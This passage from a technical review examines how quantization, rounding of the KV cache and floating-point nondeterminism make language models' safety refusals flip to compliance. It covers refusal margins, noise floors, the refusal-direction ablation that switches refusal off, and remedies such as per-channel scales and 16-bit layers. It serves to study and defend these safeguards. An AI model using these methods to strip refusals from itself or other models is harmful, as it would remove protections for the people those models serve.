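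Xu and colleagues suggest why refusal margins might be small in some models. If a single critical layer decides all refusals, their margins should be correlated and vary little, whereas refusals that draw on many layers combine contributions from each. This could explain differences between models, but the argument assumes that the layers contribute independently and doesn't compare refusals with other answers.

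Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* tested whether a model's uncertainty about its first token predicts lost refusals. Across 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds of six models, it found almost no correlation (0.08) between first-token entropy and loss of safety. AWQ made the first token less certain and GPTQ made it more certain, but both produced builds that were less safe even though their quality scores held up. With only 11 builds, the test could have missed even a fairly strong correlation.

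Entropy is also a poor substitute for the margin between refusal and compliance. If a model splits its probability between "I" and "Sorry", and both lead to a refusal, its entropy is high but the refusal may be secure. A build can also be more certain on average and still have lost the few refusals that were close to the boundary. A better measure would compare, for each prompt, the total probability of all the openings that lead to refusal with the total for those that lead to compliance.

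Sampling from the original model might take less work than other ways of finding fragile refusals. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied agents (models that call software tools) and found that quantized agents mostly made the same mistakes as the originals, but more often. Only 0.18% of the failures were new, and the distribution of wrong tool names had a 0.97 correlation with the original distribution. According to the paper, this is because a flip usually promotes the runner-up, which the original model already picked occasionally.

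By the same logic, a refusal with a small margin should sometimes fail in the original model when its replies are sampled. If the model chooses between two openings at an ordinary sampling temperature of 1, it picks the compliant one 45% of the time when the margin is 0.2 and about 5% of the time when the margin is 3. The frequency of these failures is only a rough guide to the damage from quantization. Two Qwen models in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* had original failure rates of 0.26% and 0.38%, but quantization added 0.95 percentage points to one and 0.09 to the other.

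## From one changed token to a changed reply

The flips discussed so far are mostly changes in a single prediction, made while both models read the same text. But a chat model uses each token it generates as input for the next prediction. Once rounding changes one token, the original and the low-precision model are continuing different texts, and a bound on the error of a single forward pass doesn't limit how far those texts can diverge.

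Such a bound does cover a whole reply when every token's margin is large enough. Suppose rounding changes every logit by at most η, so that it can shrink a margin by at most 2η. If every token in the original reply had a margin above 2η, the low-precision model picks the same first token, so it has the same context for the second token and picks that one too, and so on to the end. The guarantee depends on the smallest margin in the reply, and a reply of several hundred tokens usually contains at least one small margin.

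After the first changed token, both new rounding error and the altered text affect every prediction. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) argues that deviations can therefore accumulate, especially at lower precision and in longer replies. The new text isn't necessarily worse, though. For example, a reply that begins "I can't" instead of "I cannot" is still a refusal.

*Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) introduced two measures of this divergence for compressed models: the position of the first token that differs and the share of tokens that differ. The share isolates the effect of rounding only if both models read the same text throughout. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) ran such a test on Qwen3-8B. The original model answered 15 prompts, and a build with 5.7 bits per weight then read those answers and predicted each next token. Its choice differed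 from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%), all of them minor changes of wording, formatting or punctuation.

These flips were spread fairly evenly across the answers, and the paper concludes that quantization errors do not compound over longer sequences. But this conclusion holds only for this kind of test, which returns the quantized model to the original text after every flip.

### The chance that a reply stays identical

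Until the first flip, both models do read the same text, so the rate from such a test is the right one for estimating how long they stay together. If each token flips with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(first n tokens identical) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

| Flip rate per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1.9% | 83% | 15% | 0.007% |
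| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

At a disagreement rate of 1.9% per token, the chance of an identical reply falls below one half after 36 tokens. The Qwen3-8B answers averaged 435 tokens, so almost none should have been identical. As expected, the build disagreed with the original at least once on all 15 prompts.

Independence is only an approximation, partly because flip rates differ between prompts. In the Qwen3-8B test they ranged from 0.4% to 3.9%. If half of all prompts had the lowest rate and half the highest, 34% of replies would still be identical after 100 tokens, whereas the formula gives 11% at the average rate. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore tends to underestimate how many replies stay identical.

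Flip rates also vary within a reply, because flips happen mostly where margins are small. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), a small model running at low precision departed from its high-precision version on all 150 problems, and the median first departure was only 2 tokens in. A constant flip rate would have to be at least 20% to produce a median that early. The median departure came at a step more uncertain than 87% of the others, so the openings of these replies were probably much more fragile than the rest.

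The kind of token matters too. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit AWQ model with its BF16 original on mathematics problems. The two differed most at tokens that open a new line of reasoning or express hesitation, and hardly at all at tokens that carry out a calculation. Flips are therefore more likely than average at points where the text could take a different course. They also seem to come earlier on harder questions. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran models on different software and found that the replies diverged much earlier on difficult benchmarks.

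### Different replies from the same weights

Two runs can diverge even without quantization, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In BF16, for example, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.

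The example comes from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, in which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects greedy decoding. They ran four models on mathematics and programming problems in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of requests the program processes together). Each of these can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, replies to over 90% of the problems in one mathematics set differed across configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

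Here is how much the results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, varied across the 12 configurations (standard deviations):

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Reply length, BF16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
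| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 | 119 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |

Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so 9 points is about three problems. The two reasoning models write much longer replies, which gives them more chances to diverge, and their top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. In one case, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one configuration, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another.

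The instability comes mainly from the arithmetic, not from storing the weights in 16 bits. When Yuan and colleagues kept the weights in BF16 but did every calculation in FP32, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. Averaging over 64 sampled answers per problem also helped, keeping the standard deviation of BF16 accuracy across configurations below 1 point for all four models.

Later work has identified batching as a major cause. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that changing the batch size changes how a chip splits up its sums. Their replacement routines add in the same order regardless of batch size, which removes this variation on a given type of chip but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. The 2026 paper extends this consistency across different types of chip.

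None of these experiments measured refusal, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) that BF16 and FP16 runs of the same model give opposite safety verdicts on some prompts.

### Why the opening matters most for refusal

A single changed word affects the outcome more at the start of a refusal than in most text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

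Qi and colleagues then took the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, and started their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Models evidently learn from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the opening likely, and it seems to do so. When the researchers compared the chat and base models' predictions on harmful answers, the KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

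Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates there. Suppose that once a refusal is under way, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the token probabilities p with respect to the weights then satisfies

‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. When ε is small, later tokens have little left to teach the model, so training mostly changes the first ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds the training signal concentrated on early tokens, but attributes this partly to the longer chain of computation behind later ones.

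The bound relies on the softmax function, which barely responds to changes in the logits when one token has nearly all the probability. A small rounding error in the logits should therefore have little effect late in a refusal, for the same reason that training has little effect there. However, the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off at around 0.5, far from 1. At that level, rounding can still change the exact words, but many of the alternatives will be other ways of saying the same thing.

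Xu and colleagues found direct evidence by storing the KV cache in 4 bits, which turned some refusals into compliance. In Mistral-7B, 50 refusals flipped. The first token that differed from the original reply was among the first ten in 82% of them, and its median position was 6. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 465 refusals flipped, and all of them differed from the first token. The Mistral result is more informative because the model's perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so the model was broken in general and its flips are weak evidence about refusal in particular.

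Even for Mistral, an early difference does not prove that the opening caused the flip. Replies that remained refusals after quantization may have differed just as early, as the ordinary replies in *Precision on Demand* did. Also, the first token that differs is not necessarily the one that determines whether the model refuses.

### When a later token can still reverse the outcome

A model that has begun to comply also tends to continue. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models which refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests refused fewer than 10% once the reply contained 25 tokens of compliant text. If rounding changes the opening from refusal to compliance, the model will usually not return to refusing later in the reply.

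Some openings, however, are neutral, and the model refuses or complies only later. In 18% of Mistral's flipped refusals, the two replies were still identical after ten tokens, and in one they did not differ until token 31. A short compliant opening does not always lead to harmful content either. In Kaya's forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit build began with the same words, but the 4-bit build continued into harmful content more often, so the difference must have arisen later in the reply.

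Training can also make late reversals more common. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained to break off a harmful reply partway through. These models did better than ordinary ones, but the benefit faded as the harmful text got longer, and after 500 tokens they refused only about 40% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages made models suppress unsafe tokens more strongly at positions 20 to 100, from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. For a model trained this way, a flip in the first few tokens should matter less.

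The outcome is usually settled by the end of a typical reply. Xu and colleagues compared verdicts on 256-token and 512-token replies to 50 harmful prompts, and no verdict changed.

### Separating churn from shift

Most changes in wording don't change the verdict, and verdict changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If k verdicts flip and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the net change averages zero and has a standard deviation of √k. With 400 prompts and 40 flips, churn is 10% and the standard deviation of the shift in the refusal rate is 1.6 percentage points. A shift of less than about 3 points could then easily be chance.

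Extra flips from software or hardware generally raise churn, so a study has to compare churn after quantization with churn on the same test without quantization.

### A noise floor for quantization studies

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured this directly in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They used two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which answer a question by choosing one option from a fixed list. Each comparison covered the same 2,400 decisions from 12 public tasks, such as recognizing what a customer wants or answering exam questions.

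A typical comparison of a quantized model with its original changes more than the precision. The two models often run on different serving engines (the programs that load a model and handle requests) and always on separately started servers. They may also batch requests differently or use different kernels, the low-level routines that carry out each operation. Blagojevich and Sunderland changed these one at a time. In the table, NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format, used here for both weights and activations.

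| What changed | Decisions flipped, Clef-flash | Decisions flipped, Clef |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Serving engine, BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit: Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| 8-bit: FP8 | 51 | 39 |
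| 4-bit: Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit: NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

The largest effect without quantization was 22 flips, or 0.92% of decisions. The 4-bit builds flipped 3.5% to 5.8% of decisions, clearly more than any other change did. The 8-bit results are closer to the floor, and Q8_0 flipped barely more decisions than restarting the NVFP4 build did.

Before analyzing any quantization results, the researchers registered five predictions. Three held for Clef-flash: 4-bit effects exceeded every other source, changing the kernel flipped some decisions but no more than restarts did, and llama.cpp gave identical results after a restart. The other two failed because the researchers underestimated the effect of 8-bit quantization relative to the noise. They expected FP8 to have no more effect than a BF16 restart, but FP8 flipped 51 decisions and the restart flipped none. They also expected a change of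 engine to flip at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization, but it flipped fewer. An exploratory rerun on the larger model gave the same five outcomes.

One cannot simply subtract the floor from the result, because some changes cancel. FP8 flipped 51 of Clef-flash's decisions relative to BF16 on the same engine, but only 47 relative to BF16 on a different engine. Which decisions flip is also partly accidental, even when the total is stable. Three separately started servers running Clef's NVFP4 build differed from the reference on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, but they also differed from one another on 4 to 22.

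Clef's two 4-bit builds show why churn and shift need separate reporting. On the full set of 31,275 questions, Q4_K_M changed 1,000 answers: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. The net loss of 6 is well within the standard deviation of 29 expected from chance alone. NVFP4 changed 1,502 answers, 762 from right to wrong and 560 from wrong to right. Its net loss of 202 is more than five standard deviations from zero, so this build did shift toward wrong answers.

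These floors come from one chip and from models that make each decision in a single pass. Small differences can grow larger in generated replies. Blagojevich and Sunderland note that *The Silent Hyperparameter*, which studied generated text, found that changing only the engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. The 0.92% is therefore not a safe allowance for a study of refusals.

### How much refusals vary without quantization

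*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides a baseline for how often refusals change. Four unquantized models replied to 876 harmful requests at four sampling temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Another language model labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed at least once.

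| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so the variation in the first column must come from the arithmetic or the judge. Larsen attributes much of it to batched processing on GPUs. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge labeled the identical replies differently on 9 of those 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts, so it accounts for at least a ninth of the model's 81 label changes at that temperature.

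The size of the floor also depends on how replies are labelled. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label across the 20 runs. That falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Much of the instability came from requests whose harm is debatable. In the Llama analysis, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable by Larsen's criterion, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

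These percentages are not directly comparable with the churn between two builds, because a prompt has more chances to change its label in five runs than in two. The rate at which one run matches the majority of five allows a fairer comparison. For Llama, this rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Two runs can disagree only if at least one differs from the majority, so they disagree on at most 2.6% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the noise could be as large as the churn from 4-bit quantization.

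Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though labels were least stable there. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may have become less coherent and so less useful to someone making a harmful request.

The floor also depends on how a study runs its models. Kaya's repeated greedy runs gave identical replies, so reruns added no churn, yet the 8-bit builds still changed up to about 10% of labels, with little net shift. A study that attributes lost refusals to quantization should run the original at least twice on the engine that serves the quantized build, restart the quantized build and run it again, and have the judge label some identical replies more than once. If it samples its replies, it also needs several seeds for each build, because a single pair of runs cannot separate the effect of rounding from random variation in sampling.

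## Whether refusal lies in the directions that rounding damages most

The geometric idea in premise 4 is that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations, and that rounding distorts these directions more than others. Testing this requires knowing where a model represents refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a place in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream. If μ is the average stream for harmful instructions and ν the average for harmless ones, the difference

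r = μ − ν

is a candidate for the refusal direction. Every layer and every token position after the instruction gives a different candidate, so they picked the one that best controlled refusal on other prompts. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, there are two ways to intervene on a stream x:

remove the direction: x ← x − (r̂·x) r̂

add the direction: x ← x + r

Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

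Later work suggests that a single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing, and found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, though those for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal. The geometric idea requires only that the directions be few compared with the thousands of dimensions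 in the stream.

### Signal and noise in a few dimensions

Xu and colleagues put the idea in terms of signal-to-noise ratios. Let h be an activation vector with d entries, S a subspace of k dimensions that carries refusal, and Π_S h the part of h inside S. If rounding adds noise with variance σ² equally in every direction, then

SNR_full = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

SNR_S = ‖Π_S h‖² / (kσ²)

SNR_S = α · SNR_full, with α = (‖Π_S h‖²/k) / (‖h‖²/d).

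The ratio α is the average energy (squared size) per dimension in S divided by the average over the whole vector. Suppose SNR_full is 100, so that noise adds 1% to the energy. If α is 0.01, SNR_S is 1, and the noise in S is as strong as the refusal signal. If α is 1, refusal is no more exposed to noise than the representation as a whole.

The relation follows exactly from the assumption about the noise. Under that assumption, the noise per dimension is the same everywhere, so occupying few dimensions doesn't by itself make refusal fragile. Refusal is at greater risk only if its signal is weak.

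Xu and colleagues assume that the signal is weak. They propose an α of 0.001 to 0.01, which would make refusal 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable. They inferred this range from the effect they wanted to explain, that refusal can collapse while perplexity hardly changes, and did not measure it from the activations.

To support premise 4, one would have to show that α is lower for refusal than for other behaviors in the same model. Even a measured α of 0.01 for refusal would not show that refusal breaks first. In many models, a few huge coordinates hold much of the energy, so almost any direction that avoids them has a low α, including directions that matter for grammar or arithmetic. Perplexity also depends on particular directions, through the logits, rather than literally averaging over dimensions. The logits are computed after a normalization step that often shrinks the largest coordinates.

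### How outlier channels set the step size

The other half of the theory doesn't depend on α. It concerns the channels (coordinates) of the cached keys and values. Suppose all channels in a layer share one scale with b bits. The channel with the widest range R then sets the step between neighboring levels at R/(2^b − 1), and the mean squared error in every channel is about one twelfth of the step squared. If each channel c has its own scale, its error depends on its own range R_c instead. Switching from a shared scale to separate ones therefore removes this share of the squared error in the channels S that matter for refusal:

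PCR = 1 − mean(R_S²) / R²

Per-channel reduction (PCR) is the percentage by which squared rounding error falls when each channel has its own scale instead of sharing one. If an outlier channel has a range of 10 and the refusal channels each have a range of 1, a shared 4-bit scale has a step of 10/15, or 0.67. Each refusal channel then spans only 1.5 steps and loses most of its detail. With separate scales, the step for a refusal channel is 0.067 and its squared error falls to a hundredth, which gives a PCR of 99%.

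| Range of refusal channels, relative to the outlier | Steps spanned with a shared 4-bit scale | PCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 19% |
| 100% | 15 | 0% |

Xu and colleagues prove this formula under the usual approximation that values are spread evenly within each step, which becomes rough when a channel spans only one or two steps. It describes squared error, though, and not refusals. In their experiments they measure a different quantity with the same name:

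PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

They expect the two versions to rise and fall together because they assume that more distortion in the refusal channels always makes a refusal more likely to flip. All the percentages below use the second version.

### Refusals lost when the cache is rounded

The experiments covered eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts in five sets, 541 of which test instruction following rather than safety. For the nine main models, these are the shares of original refusals that became compliance on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with one scale and offset per token:

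| Model | Original refusals | Lost at 4 bits | Lost at 3 bits | Lost at 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 515 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 328 | 15.2% | 17.1% | 79.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 376 | 12.5% | 12.8% | 95.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 478 | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 504 | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 488 | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
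| Gemma-2-9B | 515 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 510 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 47.1% |

Refusal collapsed at 6 bits in Qwen but only at 2 bits in Gemma, so no low bit width was safe for every model. Mistral-7B is the main evidence that a model can lose refusals with little change in perplexity, since its perplexity at 4 bits was only 1.03 times the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, perplexity rose to 31.0 at 3 bits, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

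Small margins could explain the Mistral result without any special geometry. Mistral-7B originally refused only 328 of the 520 requests, the fewest of the nine models, and Mixtral refused the next fewest. Apart from Qwen, which was broken in general, these two also lost the largest shares of their refusals at 4 bits. A model that complies with over a third of harmful requests probably has many refusals near the boundary. A system prompt telling Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its loss from 15.2% to 0.6% under the same quantizer, as one would expect if the instruction widened the margins.

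At 2 bits, some models lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just becoming more compliant. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

Errors in the keys caused most of the loss of refusals. Qwen lost 92.2% of its refusals when only the keys were rounded to 4 bits, and 0.6% when only the values were. In eight of the nine models, key errors alone accounted for at least 76% of the loss. This fits the earlier analysis of attention, since errors in the keys distort the attention scores.

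Results with FP8 suggest the same. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals when its cache was stored in E5M2 on a production server and 7.1% with the finer E4M3, compared with 0.2% for simulated 8-bit integers. Floating-point formats round large entries by large amounts, so errors in Qwen's outlier channels may have mattered more here than lost detail in the small ones.

The judge also missed some of the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, it counted 18 flipped refusals when only the keys were rounded, but only 8 when both keys and values were rounded. The extra error had made many replies short and garbled, and the judge counted them as refusals.

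### Three failure types and a diagnostic

Xu and colleagues sort the models by PCR and by how many layers are sensitive:

- If refusal depends on narrow channels, a wide outlier elsewhere ruins them ("outlier-crushes-safety"). PCR is high, and finer scales should help.
- If refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves ("outlier-as-safety"), PCR is low, and the remedy is to keep the most sensitive layers in 16 bits.
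- If refusal depends on many layers ("multi-layer dilution"), fixing one layer is not enough, whatever the PCR.

The paper diagnoses a model by rounding one layer's cache at a time on at least 50 prompts to find the layer where rounding loses the most refusals. It then compares shared and separate scales at that layer on 20 prompts. Both steps together take about 35 minutes on one GPU. If the PCR is above 70% and few layers are sensitive, the recommended fix is Group-64, in which 64 channels share a scale. If the PCR is below 30%, the fix is 16-bit layers, and for values in between it is a mixture.

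The remedies often worked well. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers in 16 bits reduced its refusal losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Group-64 quantization reduced Gemma's losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7% and used about 3% more memory. The remedies restored about 97% of the lost refusals in these two models but only 52% in Mistral-7B, where losses fell from 15.2% to 7.3%.

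The procedure also selected a good remedy for OLMo-2-7B, whose model family the researchers had not used when developing it. PCR was 100%, and Group-64 cut the loss from 64.3% to 1.8%. On 200 new prompts, it cut the loss from 58.0% to zero. But the standard 20 prompts had produced no flips, so the researchers needed all 63 prompts in their calibration set. Even then, the PCR of 100% was based on only six flipped refusals.

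Finer scales reduce rounding error wherever refusal lies, so they can restore refusal even if it does not lie in the directions that rounding damages most. The better test is whether PCR predicts how much each model gains from finer scales, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The most favorable result comes from rotation, which mixes the channels before rounding so that none dominates the scale. At 2 bits, rotation eliminated Gemma's losses, reduced those of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and increased Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%. Gemma had the highest PCR of the four and Qwen the lowest.

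A broader test used KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scales, on eight models. At 2 bits, KIVI recovered 97% of the lost refusals in Gemma and in Mistral-Small-24B. But it recovered only 22% in DeepSeek, which had the second-highest PCR, and about the same share in Qwen, which had nearly the lowest. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and recovery is 0.14. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PCR is more reliable for predicting whether a remedy helps than for predicting how much it helps.

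The failure types also depend on the prompts. On the 63-prompt set, rounding a single layer's cache flipped more than 10% of Yi-1.5-9B's refusals for 33 of its 48 layers, which made it the clearest case of dilution. On AdvBench, no layer flipped more than 5.9%. Qwen's PCR was 54.5% on the small set, but the AdvBench figures (82.9% of refusals lost with a shared scale and 21.4% with separate ones) give 74%. The published thresholds would prescribe Group-64 for a PCR of 74%, but Qwen lost 88.2% of its refusals with Group-64 at 4 bits. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that AdvBench led to the same prescriptions.

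No model had a PCR below 30%, so the outlier-as-safety type has no clear example. The researchers consider Qwen the closest, but it lost 16.1% of its refusals when they rounded only the widest 5% of channels in its most sensitive layer, and 75.1% when they rounded only the other 95%.

In a later version of the study, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou suggest that refusal ranges from concentrated in some models to distributed in others, depending on their training. That would reconcile the single-direction and many-direction accounts. But Yi's results changed between prompt sets, which makes it hard to place a model on such a range.

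### Error along the refusal direction in the cache study

Xu and colleagues computed a refusal direction at the most sensitive layer of Qwen and of Mistral-7B, then projected the cache's 3-bit rounding error onto it. The projection averaged 7.50 in Qwen and 0.91 in Mistral, a ratio of 8.2.

Most of that ratio comes from the size of the error rather than its direction. The total error was 4.5 times as large in Qwen (131.7) as in Mistral (29.2), while the share of its length along the refusal direction was less than twice as large (about 5.7% compared with 3.1%). The comparison is hard to interpret because the refusal direction came from the residual stream and the error from the cached keys and values, which the model computes from the stream using further matrices.

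Qwen's first layer is its most sensitive, and an error there passes through every later layer. Qwen's loss of refusals therefore looks more like general damage at the start of the network than selective damage to refusal.

### What weight rounding does to the direction

Studies of weight rounding have tested the geometric idea more directly, and most of their results are negative. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) recomputed the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After quantization with AWQ or with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. Removing the direction still switched refusal off, and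 adding it still switched refusal on.

Pruning half the weights moved the direction much further, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why pruned models tend to be less safe than quantized ones. Their figures support this only loosely. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 had almost the same cosine (0.35 and 0.34), but one complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, about the same as the original's 16%, while the other complied with 60%. Some of the low cosines also compare directions from different layers or token positions. Chhabra and Khalili did not report compliance for the quantized models, so they could not show whether those models' behavior changed while the direction stayed the same.

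Kadadekar measured the refusal direction in 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds of six models, including builds that had lost up to 68 points of refusal without losing measured quality. The cosine with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every build and did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others (p = 0.61). A test on 11 builds could miss a modest difference, but a model can clearly lose much of its refusal without the direction rotating far.

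Kadadekar also measured quantization error in individual neurons. In each layer, the study labeled the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts as safety-associated. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless builds (p = 0.98), so it did not predict which builds would fail. It also does not establish that the higher error is specific to safety. Neurons whose activations differ greatly between prompts may simply have large activations, and Kadadekar did not compare them with neurons chosen in the same way for mathematics or grammar.

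### Movement along the direction

Kaya measured how far each prompt's activations moved along the original refusal direction, whereas a cosine measures whether that direction has turned. The measurements covered the real 4-bit builds and the builds with reversed, scaled and random errors. A lower position along the original direction should mean less refusal.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
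| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit build | −0.80 | +0.13 |
| Mirror (reversed error) | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Doubled error | −2.16 | −0.33 |
| Correlation with change in compliance, across builds | −0.44 | −0.54 |

The real builds moved in the direction expected from their behavior. Qwen2.5-3B, which had become more compliant, moved away from refusal, and Llama-3.2-3B, which had become less compliant, moved slightly toward it. Reversing the error reversed the movement in both models.

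The Qwen movement also follows the second-order formula from the section on backward error. Calculated from the real and mirror builds, the linear term is −0.47 and the quadratic term is −0.34. These predict a movement of −0.32 for half the error and −2.27 for double, close to Kaya's measurements of −0.36 and −2.16. The same calculation fails for Llama, where it predicts +0.26 for double the error but the measured value is −0.33.

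Movement along the direction nevertheless predicted behavior poorly. One of Qwen's random-noise builds moved by −0.66 and its MXFP4 build by −0.61, nearly as far as the real 4-bit build, but neither became significantly more compliant. When Qwen's 4-bit build wrote the openings of its own replies, it moved even further (−1.42), again without a significant change in compliance. Doubling the error in Llama produced its largest drop in compliance, even though it moved the model away from refusal. Across builds, the correlation between movement and compliance was statistically significant for Llama (p = 0.047) but not for Qwen (p = 0.10).

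### How refusals can disappear while the direction survives

This is partly because the refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so an error that shifts every prompt equally cancels out. Suppose harmful prompts are spread evenly between 5.2 and 6.8 on the refusal axis, harmless prompts average 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If quantization lowers every prompt by 1, the two averages fall from 6 and 2 to 5 and 1. The direction is unchanged because the difference is still 4, but half the harmful prompts are now below the refusal threshold.

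Averaging also removes most of the error that varies from prompt to prompt. Chhabra and Khalili averaged over 128 prompts of each kind, which shrinks independent random errors in each average by a factor of about 11, but it doesn't reduce the errors that affect the model's decision on a single prompt.

The cosine also ignores length. If the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrank by half without changing direction, the cosine would still be 1, but every refusal could be closer to the boundary. Kadadekar lists the direction's length as something still to test. Even at a cosine of 0.97, the new direction has a component at right angles to the original with 24% of the new direction's length.

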